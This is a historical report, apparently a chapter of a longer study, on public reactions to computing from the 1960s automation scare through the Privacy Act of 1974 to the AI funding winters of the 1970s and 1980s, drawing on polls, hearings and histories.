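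The 8% figure might have been higher a few years earlier. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 4.5% in 1965, so the scare was already fading when Harris ran the poll. Marist also paraphrases the question, and a small change in wording can greatly affect the results, as the factory workers' answers in 1955 showed. In a labour force of about 75 million, 8% would be six million people, more than were out of work at the start of 1961. Still, even if the true figure in 1961 was three times as high, most people did not feel threatened.

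Comparing the Harris poll with a University of Michigan survey suggests that people worried more about the country than about themselves. Early in 1963 the university's quarterly survey of consumers found, as Time reported, that "worries, especially about unemployment, are widespread", although 39% of families were earning more than a year before. But the surveys were two years apart, and the Michigan respondents were worried about unemployment from any cause, so the results are consistent with a gap but don't measure its size.

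Factory workers may have been an exception. Three in five of those with an opinion opposed "automation" in 1955, a year of low unemployment, and they were much closer to the machines than the average American. Lee's 1963 survey found less unease among people who had more contact with computers, but his educated respondents used computers as tools for their own work, while a machinist had reason to think automation might replace him. In 1963, *Life* photographed one new machine tool, the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. Akst recounts that a union official at a plant that had installed one expected 60% of the members to lose their jobs unless the working week became shorter.

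The strikes were probably what most people noticed. In March 1963, after disputes at New York's newspapers and on the East Coast docks, The Harvard Crimson's *Toward Full Employment* complained that public concern had focused on "the melodrama of strikes rather than on the tragedy of unemployment". Readers without newspapers tended to blame unions for protecting unnecessary jobs. This was a kind of public anger about automation, but much of it targeted the workers who resisted the machines.

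### Retraining and bargaining

President John F. Kennedy proposed a federal retraining programme on 25 May 1961, in the same speech in which he called for a moon landing. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, he wanted to train several hundred thousand workers over four years to replace skills that automation and industrial change had made obsolete. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act the following March. The act paid for courses, gave trainees a living allowance, and required the government to study how technology was changing employment.

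The programme began as a response to automation, but its purpose soon shifted to reducing poverty. As unemployment fell, experienced workers found jobs without it, and officials turned increasingly to young people and to adults with little schooling. This new purpose kept the programme going after the automation scare ended, until Congress replaced it with a broader employment programme in 1973.

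Unions mostly bargained over the terms on which employers could automate. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, thought automation "more blessing than curse", in the words of a historian quoted by The American Interest, partly because it would remove the dirtiest jobs. But he wanted a guaranteed annual wage, so that employers would save less by replacing people. Ford granted part of this in 1955, when it agreed to supplement laid-off workers' state unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. The union also had contract clauses, some dating from 1940, on layoffs caused by new methods. The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, but Reuther was unenthusiastic.

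Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960, the Pacific coast longshoremen's union gave up its work rules, letting employers bring in machinery and stop using unnecessarily large gangs. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and wage guarantees, and promised that registered longshoremen would not lose their jobs to machines. The agreement did nothing for the people Congressman Holland was worried about, those who might have found work on the docks later.

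These disputes count as backlash when workers struck, but few of the unions were trying to stop the technology. Unlike most of the public, union members could lose a great deal from a particular machine and had contracts through which to demand compensation.

### The commission of 1966

Senators disagreed about what a commission on automation should do. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) reprints the competing proposals. Javits wanted to find out how machines displaced workers and how to help those workers. Senator Philip Hart wanted to direct new technology towards unmet needs in American communities. Congress combined the two aims in August 1964 and gave the commission about a year to do its work.

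The commission's 14 members included Reuther, Bell, the economist Robert Solow and the civil rights leader Whitney Young. Snyder served until he died in April 1965. His replacement, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, took no part in recommendations about computers because his company sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the government had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two members were economists.

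*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, rejected the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make jobs obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year since. The commission considered this a substantial increase but not a sharp break, and outside agriculture growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. It also estimated that a major discovery took about 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, so most inventions that could matter by 1976 already existed in a recognisable form.

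The central argument was about demand. To keep unemployment from rising, output has to grow as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, minus any fall in working hours. By the commission's figures, that was about 2.8 + 1.5 − 0.3, or 4% a year. Output grew by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell.

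The commission's figures give another reason to doubt that machines were to blame. It calculated that unemployment would have held steady between 1953 and 1960 if growth had been 0.4 percentage points higher each year. The same formula implies that output per hour rose only about 1.6% a year, well below the postwar trend. If automation had been destroying jobs unusually fast, productivity should have been growing unusually fast too. However, the commission says elsewhere that productivity rose faster than usual in the late 1950s, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

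The commission's members agreed on this analysis but not on its tone. Reuther and four others regretted that the report lacked urgency. Philip Sporn, a power company executive, and the president of Texas Instruments thought it said too little about the benefits of technology.

The commission's recommendations were much bolder than its diagnosis. Some came close to what the Triple Revolution committee had asked for, although the commission had rejected that committee's economic analysis.

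| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Government as employer of last resort | Congress paid for temporary public jobs in 1971 and 1973, but guaranteed nobody work |
| A floor under family income | The House passed a version in 1970, but the Senate did not. Poor elderly, blind and disabled people got a federal minimum in 1974 |
| Fourteen years of free public education | No national programme |
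| National computerised job matching | Cities and states built job banks from 1968, but a national one came only in the 1990s |
| Federal control of state employment offices | Not adopted |
| Permanent help for families moving from declining areas | No general programme |
| Study of insurance for private pensions | Congress created a federal pension insurer in 1974 |

Even where a law resembles a recommendation, the commission may have had little to do with it. Pension insurance, for example, owed much to the 1963 closure of the carmaker Studebaker's main American plant, which left thousands of workers without the pensions they had expected. When the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8%. The chairman, Howard Bowen, acknowledged in the report's introduction that public concern had shifted and people were starting to worry about inflation.

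### Why the scare ended

Falling unemployment is the most obvious explanation for why the alarm faded, and the timing supports it. Robinson was already calling automation "a surprisingly tame pussycat" on 7 February 1965, after unemployment had dropped below 5%. The commission attributed that drop to tax cuts and other fiscal policies that began in 1964. The alarm was already fading when the first American ground combat units landed in Vietnam in March 1965, though many writers credit the war with ending it, and The American Interest links the end of the debate to wartime unemployment of 3.4%. The war did push unemployment lower and give people something else to argue about.

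Automation was also spreading more slowly than the alarmed writers had expected. A survey for the commission found that 16 of the 36 largest industries were unlikely to see any automation in the next decade. General Motors had begun using Unimate, the first industrial robot, at a plant in 1961, but manufacturers had plenty of labour and little interest in a costly, unproven machine. Slow adoption helps explain why so few people lost their jobs to machines, but it explains less about when people became alarmed, because computers themselves were spreading quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. By early 1965 at least 20,000 were in use outside government, and the number was growing by about 500 a month.

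The 1970s suggest that unemployment alone cannot explain public attention to automation. After the recession of 1973–74, unemployment rose to 8.5%, and automation began to do more harm to American industry. Yet according to The American Interest, there was hardly any debate about automation, and politicians blamed foreign competition, especially from Japan. Fear for jobs returned with the microchip at the end of the decade. Until then, automation got little attention even as it spread and did more damage, which is what this report means by complacency.

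Research on the subject also came late. *Technological Advance in an Expanding Economy, 1967* (Mueller, 1976) describes a national survey of how new machines had affected workers' pay, promotion and job security. The survey took place a year after the commission reported.

Forecasts of mass unemployment in the 1960s failed badly, but warnings about particular workers and places were much more accurate. People who call the scare a false alarm usually look at the national unemployment rate, and by that measure they are right. In 1956, Bell called visions of a jobless population "silly" but warned that many workers, particularly older ones, might struggle to find suitable jobs again and that small parts of the country might become depressed. Coal mining employment had already fallen by 46% between 1947 and 1954, with severe effects in Appalachia. Farm machinery had pushed many Black workers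 off the land and into cities just as factories were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have taken. The commission described all of this in the same report that rejected the case for mass unemployment.

American men fared worse over the longer term, although machines were only part of the reason. The economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, whom Akst cites, found that median earnings for men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for those who had not finished high school. Trade, competition from women and immigrants entering the labour force, and the recession at the end of the period also contributed.

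More direct evidence comes from metalworking, the trade of the men around the Milwaukee-Matic. Computer-controlled machine tools began to spread through it in the 1970s, when few people were still discussing automation. *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States* finds that workers who were more exposed to these tools reported less confidence in American institutions and identified less with the Democratic Party. So automation may have changed workers' politics years after the public debate had faded.

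## Data banks, privacy and distrust of computers, 1965–1980

As fear of automation faded, a plan to organize government statistics started a different argument about computers. By 1965, some 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers who wanted to study poverty or employment often couldn't find out what data existed. That April, a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a National Data Center, which would preserve the agencies' files and prepare results for researchers. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013), a history by a Census Bureau author, traces the plan from this proposal to its abandonment.

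Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the Bureau of the Budget, endorsed the plan in December 1965. He thought its main value lay in linking records. An economist might, for example, match people's tax returns with their employment histories to see how losing a job affected later income. The published results would be only averages and tables, but staff could match two records only if both identified the person, such as by name or social security number. A centre that linked records would therefore hold most of what an official would need to compile a file on a named citizen. Dunn's report barely discussed this, an omission he later called "a gigantic oversight".

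Two congressional subcommittees held hearings on the plan in June and July 1966. Its supporters could not explain how their centre would differ from a system for compiling dossiers. Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey congressman who chaired the House hearings, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". He was also concerned about errors in the data and misuse by staff or people with remote access.

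The *New York Times* warned of an "Orwellian nightmare", the *Wall Street Journal* called the plan an "incipient octopus", and *Time* wrote that Gallagher saw the centre as a "computerized fact vampire". The Daughters of the American Revolution, a conservative women's organisation, passed a resolution against it. Many of the articles Kraus quotes are ones Gallagher had placed in the Congressional Record, so they probably overstate how united the press was, but opposition clearly crossed political lines.

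The Bureau of the Budget gave up its plan for the centre in stages. In 1967 it offered to store only summaries and samples, so that the centre would not hold records on everyone. It drafted a bill but never sent it to Congress, and by 1970 nobody at the Bureau was working on the plan. Opponents had stopped the centre with just a few years of hearings and bad publicity.

Some critics described a computer that nobody could yet build. One North Carolina newspaper expected the computer eventually to hold "the life history of every citizen". In January 1967 the Census Bureau said that the state of the records and of computer technology made it impossible to match most government files. Most of the critics were talking about the future and did not think that computers could already do this, so they were not making the mistake of overattribution. By the mid-1980s federal agencies were comparing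 whole databases to look for fraud, as critics had feared they eventually would.

### From one computer to every federal file

Federal agencies kept their existing files after the centre was blocked. A Senate survey of the agencies, begun in 1966, found more than three billion records on individuals, including criminal histories and mental health records. Gallagher complained in 1970 that the government had gone ahead with "slightly less ambitious versions" of the centre, including an Army data bank on protest groups. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina then led a four-year study that counted 858 federal data banks, though some agencies did not reply to his questions.

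Alan Westin and Michael Baker investigated data banks in 1972 and found computerisation less harmful than critics had claimed, according to *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1986). The rules they proposed also covered paper files.

In 1973, an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed the remedy that Congress later adapted in the Privacy Act of 1974. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (Ware, 1973) describes the committee's proposal that Congress enact a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated systems of personal data, with civil and criminal penalties. The code's main principles were that no record system should be secret, that people should be able to see and correct their own records, and that nobody should use information for a new purpose without consent.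 *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) ranks the committee's report among the more significant influences on the act.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974. It required federal agencies to publish descriptions of their record systems, to keep only relevant information, and to let people see and correct their files. Agencies needed a person's consent to disclose their record, but the act made many exceptions, including one for any "routine use" compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the information. People could sue an agency that broke the rules.

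The act was narrower than the 1973 code in one important way. EDP Analyzer (1976), a newsletter for data-processing managers, explained that the act applied to federal agencies and to contractors acting for them. Other private companies were exempt, although they made most decisions about jobs, insurance and credit. According to the act's preamble, the misuse of information systems endangered people's chances of getting all three. The act also left out most state and local record-keeping, and it created a temporary study commission instead of a permanent privacy regulator.

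One reason for the exemption is that the debate had started with a government computer. According to Flow's *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022), the main potential threat in the hearings of 1966 and 1967 was the state. Public trust in business is a poor explanation for the exemption. Californians surveyed for *Technology Observed* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) thought business leaders influenced decisions in four of six areas of technology, but didn't want them to have influence in any. Congress did regulate some companies, but through separate laws. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 had already given people access to their files at credit bureaus, and later laws covered banks and cable television.

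### What people told the pollsters

The most detailed survey of the period came from Canada, where the federal Department of Communications wanted to know whether people would accept computer services in their homes. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) describes group discussions in Toronto and Montreal in late 1970 and a national survey of 1,030 people in June 1971. Only 13% said they had any direct contact with a computer, but 72% had received something at home that a computer had printed, usually a bill.

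The survey included two statements much like those that Lee had used in the United States in 1963 and published without percentages. In Canada, 53% agreed that there is almost no limit to what computers can do, but only 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can, and 77% disagreed. Estimates of overattribution in 1971 could therefore range from a small minority to a majority, depending on the statement used. The 14% figure is the better measure, because people who agreed with "almost no limit" may have been guessing about future machines. Only 7% thought the computer more intelligent than the average person.

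People worried more about jobs and dignity than about privacy. Of those interviewed, 70% expected computers to cause unemployment, 62% agreed that computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers, and 37% saw a threat to personal privacy. But the privacy figure depended on the wording. When interviewers asked whether computers were likely to lead to breaches of confidentiality, 53% said yes. Few people in the Toronto discussions seemed concerned about privacy, since they assumed that credit bureaus and the tax office already had their details.

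The survey also found something close to a general-personal gap. While 36% expected computers to change society entirely or a great deal, only 11% expected that much change in their own lives. Half expected it in the lives of children at the time. These questions were about change of any kind, not harm specifically, and people over 50 may well have been right to expect little change for themselves.

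The Social Survey Research Centre concluded that attitudes are firm when a threat or benefit is immediate and personal, and vague when it is distant or global. The idea is plausible, but the survey supports it only weakly. The researchers sorted the answers into clusters and tried to predict each cluster from people's characteristics. They succeeded with three of the six they tried, which they described as the personal ones. But one of those three concerned benefits to scientific research, education and living standards, and one of the clusters they failed to predict included the computer's effect on the respondent's own life.

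A 1971 survey by AFIPS, a federation of computing societies, and *Time* magazine found that 54% of American adults agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, while 40% disagreed. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) put the same statement to its respondents four years later and found that 37% agreed, which it called a "rather positive shift". Creative Computing was a magazine for computer enthusiasts, so its respondents probably liked computers more than the average American did, and the lower figure is weak evidence that opinion had changed.

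Martin's case for public disillusionment rests partly on critical press coverage of ENIAC's 25th anniversary, also in 1971, but surveys of the public found mixed opinions. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a report in the magazine *Computer* on a national survey, has a title that also summarizes the results of almost every other poll of the decade.

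The best evidence on data banks comes from California. *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports a survey of 980 adults there in the summer of 1972. Interviewers described 12 possible technologies and measured support for each on a scale from −3 to +3. Urban railways had the most support, at +1.83, and data banks had the least, at −0.79, just below genetic engineering at −0.70. In the spring of 1974 the researchers reinterviewed 472 of the same people and interviewed a new sample of 316. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) reports that support for data banks was lower in the new sample, at −1.38.

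The question's wording may have lowered the score, since it was about storing masses of information on "the characteristics and behavior of the public" for government and business administrators. But people in the 1974 survey also judged whether more technology would help or hurt with ten social problems. Protecting the privacy of personal records was the only one for which more people expected harm (42%) than help (32%).

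Californians did not dislike computers in general. In the same survey, 73% said that computers had made life better. National polling by Louis Harris at the end of the decade found a similar combination:

| Survey | View of computers or their effects | View of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 1971 | 47% expected a higher standard of living | 37% saw a threat to personal privacy |
| California, spring 1974 | 73% said computers had made life better | 42% expected technology to harm the privacy of records |
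| United States, Harris, reported January 1980 | 60% said computers had improved life | About half saw a threat to privacy |

The questions differ too much for the rows to show a trend, but each survey fits Lee's finding that people can think computers useful and still be uneasy about them. By the 1970s, part of that unease was about the organisations that used computers. *Public Concerned About Privacy* (1979) summarises a Harris survey for Sentry Insurance, in which two in three Americans were concerned about computerised data banks held by business and government.

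### Protests with punched cards and bombs

Students also had reason to resent computers. Universities registered them on punched cards, which commonly carried the instruction not to "fold, spindle or mutilate" them. During the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley in 1964, protesters wore punched cards and jokingly asked the university to treat students with the same care. Their complaint, that people were becoming numbers, was one that most Canadians endorsed in 1971.

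Later protests were much more violent. In January 1969 students at Sir George Williams University in Montreal occupied the computer centre over the university's handling of complaints that a lecturer had discriminated against Black students. When police moved in on 11 February, a fire broke out, and the damage came to about $2 million. In May 1970 protesters at New York University seized an Atomic Energy Commission computer, demanded $100,000 towards bail for a jailed Black Panther, and left a burning fuse that staff put out. That August a bomb meant for the Army Mathematics Research Center at the University of Wisconsin killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who did not work at the centre.

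The main grievance in each of these attacks was racism, the Vietnam War or the treatment of political prisoners, though the attacks are easy to mistake for a backlash against computers. Computer centres were good targets because they were expensive, hard to replace and often connected with military research. The punched-card protests were more clearly about what computers stood for, but even there the students wanted the university to treat them differently, which no law about computers could have achieved.

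### Why privacy produced a law

The Privacy Act suggests that public unease leads to legislation when people have a concrete grievance and can name the institutions responsible, and when legislators have a legal remedy ready. In this case, people could not see or correct files kept on them, and a remedy was available after 1973. More people, at least in Canada, felt that computers turned people into numbers, but legislators had nobody in particular to regulate in response to that feeling and no obvious rule to impose.

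La Porte and Metlay came close to predicting the outcome in February 1973, when they wrote that politicians could make significant gains by curbing data banks. Genetic engineering was almost as unpopular as data banks, but people expected it to have little effect on their own lives, while data banks ranked fifth of the 12 technologies for personal effect. The researchers assumed but did not test that people are more likely to act on a technology that affects them personally.

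An explanation built around one law will naturally fit that law, so it needs other cases:

| Complaint | Institution to blame | Remedy on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could not check their credit files | Credit bureaus | A right to see and correct them | Law in 1970 |
| Agencies kept and shared personal files | Federal agencies | The 1973 code | Law in 1974 |
| The census made people answer personal questions | Census Bureau | Making most answers voluntary | More than 100 bills, no law |
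| Automation put people out of work | None in particular | Retraining | Law in 1962 |
| Computers treated people as numbers | None in particular | None | No law |

The explanation fits three of the five cases. The census complaint met all its conditions, and members of Congress introduced 44 bills to limit compulsory questions in 1967–68 and 70 more in the next two years, but none became law. Many users of the census, including businesses and state governments, would have lost by the change, and even Gallagher thought that voluntary answers would make the results unreliable. The retraining act of 1962 passed although nobody could name a single institution responsible for automation. A ready remedy is the only condition that all three laws share, and it was not sufficient, since most of the Automation Commission's 1966 proposals were not adopted.

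The census case suggests a further condition, that no powerful group stands to lose much. Exempting companies may have helped the Privacy Act pass, because it removed the opponents with the most money at stake. If so, the public got a law partly because it left out much of what worried them.

The nine years between the data centre proposal and the act are less of a problem for the explanation than they seem, because although the grievance and the institutions were clear by 1966, the code did not appear until July 1973. Congress acted 17 months later. But the Watergate scandal, which ended with President Nixon's resignation in August 1974, overlapped with those months and complicates the explanation. Americans learned that the White House had tried to use confidential tax records against political opponents, almost exactly the abuse that Gallagher's witnesses had feared. Ervin, whose subcommittee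 was studying data banks, also chaired the Senate's Watergate committee.

In the Californian surveys, data banks were already the least popular technology in the summer of 1972, when few people had heard of Watergate. Their score then fell by 0.59 points in two years. Watergate may have contributed to this, but support for drugs to control the behaviour of people with mental disorders fell by 0.53 points over the same period, which the scandal can hardly explain. People seem to have become warier of several technologies at once.

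Other laws also suggest that Congress would probably have passed some kind of privacy law without Watergate, though perhaps years later. The Fair Credit Reporting Act passed two years before the break-in. Sweden adopted a national data law in 1973 that covered companies as well as government, and Canada gave people access to their federal files in 1977. Watergate probably determined when the Privacy Act of 1974 passed, and it may have kept attention on government instead of business.

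Privacy was never at the top of most people's minds. In the 1974 survey, about 40% of Californians said they often thought or talked about the privacy of personal records, compared with 67% for crime and 72% for the energy crisis. An issue can therefore lead to a law even when it ranks well below others in polls, so a low ranking for AI would not mean that current AI bills will fail.

### After the law

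Concern about privacy continued after the act passed. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment found that it had grown over the previous decade and that about half of Americans considered computers a threat to privacy. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin 2003) describes steadily growing concern from 1961 to 2002. Some computer scares faded, but this one did not, at least in public attitudes. It is harder to judge how much privacy mattered to people relative to other problems, because few of these polls made that comparison.

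Official attention did decline. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that agencies assigned few people to carrying out the Privacy Act, and that only about 12% said they had checked the quality of their records. The agencies it surveyed had a few thousand microcomputers in 1980 and about 100,000 in 1985, but only about 8% of agencies had updated their privacy guidelines to deal with them. The officials responsible for the risk were complacent, while the public remained worried. Congress had written the act when most federal records were still on paper, and did not pass a law on the computer matching of files until 1988.

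## Promises and funding cuts in artificial intelligence, 1958–1993

During the automation scare and the dispute over data banks, a small group of researchers was trying to build the thinking machines that newspapers had described in 1946. Their field took its name, artificial intelligence, from a proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and most of its early money came from the American military. Its founders were often more optimistic than the journalists. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years.

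When such promises failed, sponsors sometimes stopped paying. Historians call the resulting periods of reduced funding and interest "AI winters". *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, dates the two major ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. People who expect today's enthusiasm to collapse often cite these periods. According to The Conversation, for example, the field has gone through booms and busts since its early days, and many of its current proponents seem to have forgotten why.

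| Episode | Claim | Date promised | Result | Who withdrew support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–66 | Usable translation by computer | Three to five years | Rough drafts that people had to edit | The CIA, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Later models would walk, talk and be conscious | About a year for the first machine, none for the rest | A machine that learned to sort simple images | Military agencies, during the 1960s |
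| ELIZA, 1966 | None from its maker, but some users thought it understood them | None | A program that reused the user's own words | Nobody |
| Shakey, 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person | Three to eight years | A robot that moved around a few prepared rooms | ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Edinburgh's machine intelligence laboratory, 1973 | A general science of intelligent machines | None | Progress on separate, narrow problems | Britain's Science Research Council |
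| Expert systems and the Fifth Generation, early 1980s | Programs as good as human experts, and computers that understand ordinary language | Ten years for Japan's project | Some profitable systems, many too costly to maintain | Companies, investors and the Pentagon, from about 1987 |

The last column does not include the public. Ordinary people had no money invested in these projects and, apart from ELIZA's users, had never tried one.

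### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, a machine that would learn to recognise images. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The machine Rosenblatt's team eventually built had 400 light sensors, connected through 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. After it responded to a picture, a trainer signalled whether the answer was right, and the machine changed the weights to make a correct answer more likely next time.

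This machine did not exist at the time of the announcement. Digital Computer Newsletter (1958), a Navy publication, said the pilot model was about a year from completion, but called the concept "demonstrated and proven" and claimed that it worked "without any human training or control". The demonstration was a simulation on an ordinary IBM computer. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. It could not have told a square from a triangle of about the same size. The Navy credited the perceptron with abilities it lacked, so this overattribution began with the sponsor, not with reporters.

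It is unclear how many people noticed. The Conversation describes the *Times* report as a brief story deep inside the paper. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* says the public eventually realised that the "electronic brain" was less powerful than a mouse's, but cites no poll.

The loss of faith among researchers is much better documented. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book proving that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Papert later acknowledged that they wrote it partly because they thought such machines were a waste of research money. They favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, and that approach prevailed. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications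 of the ACM, that by the 1980s neural networks, which include the perceptron, had vanished from AI textbooks. Networks with more layers later overcame the limitation, and most current AI uses them. Funders had given up on the approach that eventually worked, so a funding cut is poor evidence about what a technology will later be able to do.

### Machine translation

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer translating a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in five years, perhaps three. The Cold War made translating Russian science a priority, and the CIA alone gave the Georgetown project more than $1.3 million.

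Ten years later the CIA, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation wanted advice on whether to keep funding machine translation. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee defined machine translation as useful text produced without human translators or editors. ALPAC (1966) concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, the Georgetown team had still needed people to correct the output, and translating this way took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

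The committee also doubted that anyone needed the machines. About 500 translators were registered with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. A government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee was puzzled that agencies would spend large sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry".

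Winfred Lehmann, who had led a translation project at the University of Texas, recalled in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that the report cut off funding abruptly. But Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science* soon after the report came out, wrote that the agencies had been growing more pessimistic and reducing their spending for four or five years. The committee probably completed a decline in funding that had started around 1962.

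Georgetown's new director, R. Ross Macdonald, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four to five years, at least as long a wait as Dostert had predicted in 1954. Macdonald also admitted that earlier exaggeration had turned many people against the idea. Some users were content with much less than had been promised. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations from Russian because the translations arrived quickly.

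### ELIZA and Shakey

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, is the clearest case of people attributing a mind to a computer when nobody had promised them one. It imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords in what the user typed and putting the user's own words into a question, so a remark about a mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. It had no model of what the words meant. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts Weizenbaum's shock at users' reactions. He recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

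A few years before ELIZA ran on MIT's shared computer system, Ulric Neisser had found hardly any tendency there to treat the machine as a person. Conversation probably made the difference, and Robert Lee had suspected that it might undo the reassuring effect of familiarity. The evidence for ELIZA's effect is a handful of anecdotes, and nobody counted how many users believed that it understood them. But if the belief comes from the experience of talking to a machine, it doesn't depend on press coverage or promises, so a fall in investors' enthusiasm would not end it.

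Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, was a serious attempt at some of what reporters described. It used its sensors to build a model of its surroundings, planned actions within that model, and then tried to carry them out. In November 1970 *Life* magazine introduced it as an "electronic person" and quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and Shakey's builders heavily criticised the article. One of them, Charles Rosen, later called it a good article in some ways because it brought them notoriety.

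ARPA soon stopped paying for the robot. Minsky's supposed deadline passed in 1978 with no sign that the public was angry or that anyone had asked the public about it. The project did produce a lasting method for finding the shortest route through a map. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that by-products like this could have made early AI a good investment, even though it achieved none of its main goals.

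### Lighthill and the disputed first winter

The usual account of the first AI winter starts in Britain in 1973, when the Science Research Council published a report on AI by Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. According to this account, British support then collapsed, and funders elsewhere also became sceptical.

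Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, and that the report's wider effect, if any, is unclear. In the United States, Congress was restricting ARPA to research with a direct military use because of Vietnam-era worries about the military's power over universities. This restriction would have hurt AI laboratories even if they had kept all their promises.

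Haigh's main evidence is membership growth in SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the report and about 23% a year in what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of English-language books throughout the 1970s.

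Society membership is cheap, so these figures measure interest rather than funding. AI may also only have kept pace with computer science as a whole, in which American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a rise of about 20% a year. But the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and none of these figures shows people leaving the field. Haigh accepts that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which would explain why people in the field remember a winter. Galanos (2023), who studies AI's connections with the internet, also urges historians to think beyond winters and summers.

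### Expert systems and the bust of 1987

The second AI winter, which nobody disputes, followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying hundreds of if-then rules. To build one, "knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules, and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

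The best-known system, XCON, successfully turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing configurations. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how start-ups multiplied and large companies set up AI groups. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Feigenbaum campaigned for Congress to respond with "a kind of space shuttle program". The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its tests.

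At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan's government would abandon its computing effort, AI start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to escape the stigma. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

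Much of it happened roughly on schedule. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed the same year. Companies found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the programs meant to replace experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At an assumed and generous $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which was still less than DEC said the systems saved. Few other companies could have justified such a team, and those with smaller savings had good reason to stop buying.

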